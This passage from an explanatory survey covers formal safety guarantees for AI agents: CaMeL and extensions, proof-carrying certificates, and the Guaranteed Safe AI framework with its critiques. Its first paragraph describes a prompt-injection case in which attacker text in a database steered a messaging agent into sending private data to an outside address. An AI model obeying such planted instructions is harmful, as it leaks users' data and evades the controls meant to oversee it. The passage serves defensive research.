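The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. The coordinating agent inserted text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated these instructions as a trusted request, so an attacker's text in the database could change its plan. As a result, the system sent private data to an outside address.

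A team that built a benchmark for groups of agents found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. The 0.2% is a good test result but not a guarantee, since the team had already shown how to break the combined system. Sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels reduced attack success to 0.0%. It also lowered task performance, though only modestly for the strongest models.

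Rules that apply to one call at a time can't express every requirement on a whole run. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or escalated before the agent finishes. The agent breaks this rule by leaving out a necessary call, so no individual call violates it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take and checks the rule on every path before the agent calls any tool. If a path breaks the rule, the model can use it as a counterexample to repair the plan. Loops could make the number of paths infinite, so CaMeLoT simplifies the loops in a way that may make it reject safe plans but is meant to avoid missing any violation.

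The restricted version of Python that CaMeL uses for plans is another weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. A stricter language would make this easier, but the privileged model would have to write its plans in that language.

CaMeL also protects the plan from outsiders but doesn't guarantee that the plan is good. If the privileged model misunderstands the request or has harmful aims, the interpreter will run its plan unless a security policy forbids a step. False information can still do damage within an approved plan, for example by making a summary wrong. A user's protection from a misbehaving model therefore depends on the policies, which people have to write.

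An experiment in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) shows how many unsafe actions an incomplete set of rules can allow. In the system tested, each action needs a machine-checked proof that certain conditions hold before and after it, and the proofs link together over a run. In tests with files in a sandbox, the system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had inserted and none of the harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The system let the remaining third through because its conditions didn't rule them out, not because any proofs were false, and its log showed which conditions needed extending.

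### Guaranteed safe AI

A much more ambitious proposal is to prove limits on an AI system's effects on the world, not only on its tool calls. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set it out in 2024, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
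- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. The AI system can remain uninterpretable, because the verifier can check the system's plans or programs before anyone uses them. The quadrotor proof is a small example of all three parts: the equations of motion are the world model, the required height is the specification, and CORA is the verifier.

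The main objection is that nobody can write down the rest of the world this way. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that we lack both the models and the detailed measurements to extend them to most physical threats. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, a verifier would need a model of the human body that predicts its effects. Social harms are even harder to rule out, because proving that a piece of advice won't start a bank run would require a model of how thousands of people will react to it and to each other. The specification is also a problem, because harm has no formal definition.

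An error in the world model limits the guarantee however good the proof is. If the proved probability of harm is *p* when the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters is *q*, then

probability of harm ≤ *p* + *q*.

A proof might reduce *p* to one in a billion, but if *q*, the chance of a serious modeling error, is 1%, the overall limit is still about 1%. The verifier can't prove a value for *q* because its proofs assume the model is correct.

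Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect the specification and represent uncertain details as ranges, as the vehicle benchmark does with its disturbance. This works well when the ranges are narrow. But for a molecule's effects on the body or a crowd's reaction to news, a range that covers the real uncertainty may be so wide that the verifier has to reject every useful action.

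They also suggest starting with narrow uses where good models exist, such as controlling a power grid, and using AI to help write the models and proofs. This restriction makes the proposal much more plausible, because engineers already know the relevant physics and can decide in advance which signals the AI may send. But it gives up the generality that makes an agent useful in an office or on the open web. People would still need to judge whether a model matches reality, although AI help with the proofs could give them more time to do so.

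Progress since 2024 has mostly been on parts of the framework. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a program on it called Safeguarded AI. CaMeLoT has a specification and a verifier, but its world model describes only the order of tool calls and the origin of the data, not how the calls affect people. Koomullil's certificates check whether an output meets a stated condition. Koomullil writes that checking it against reality "requires a formalization of the world and we do not attempt it". For neural controllers, where the world model is already an equation, Sasaki and colleagues found that the four tools proved and disproved essentially the same cases in 2026 as in 2025, though one had become much faster.
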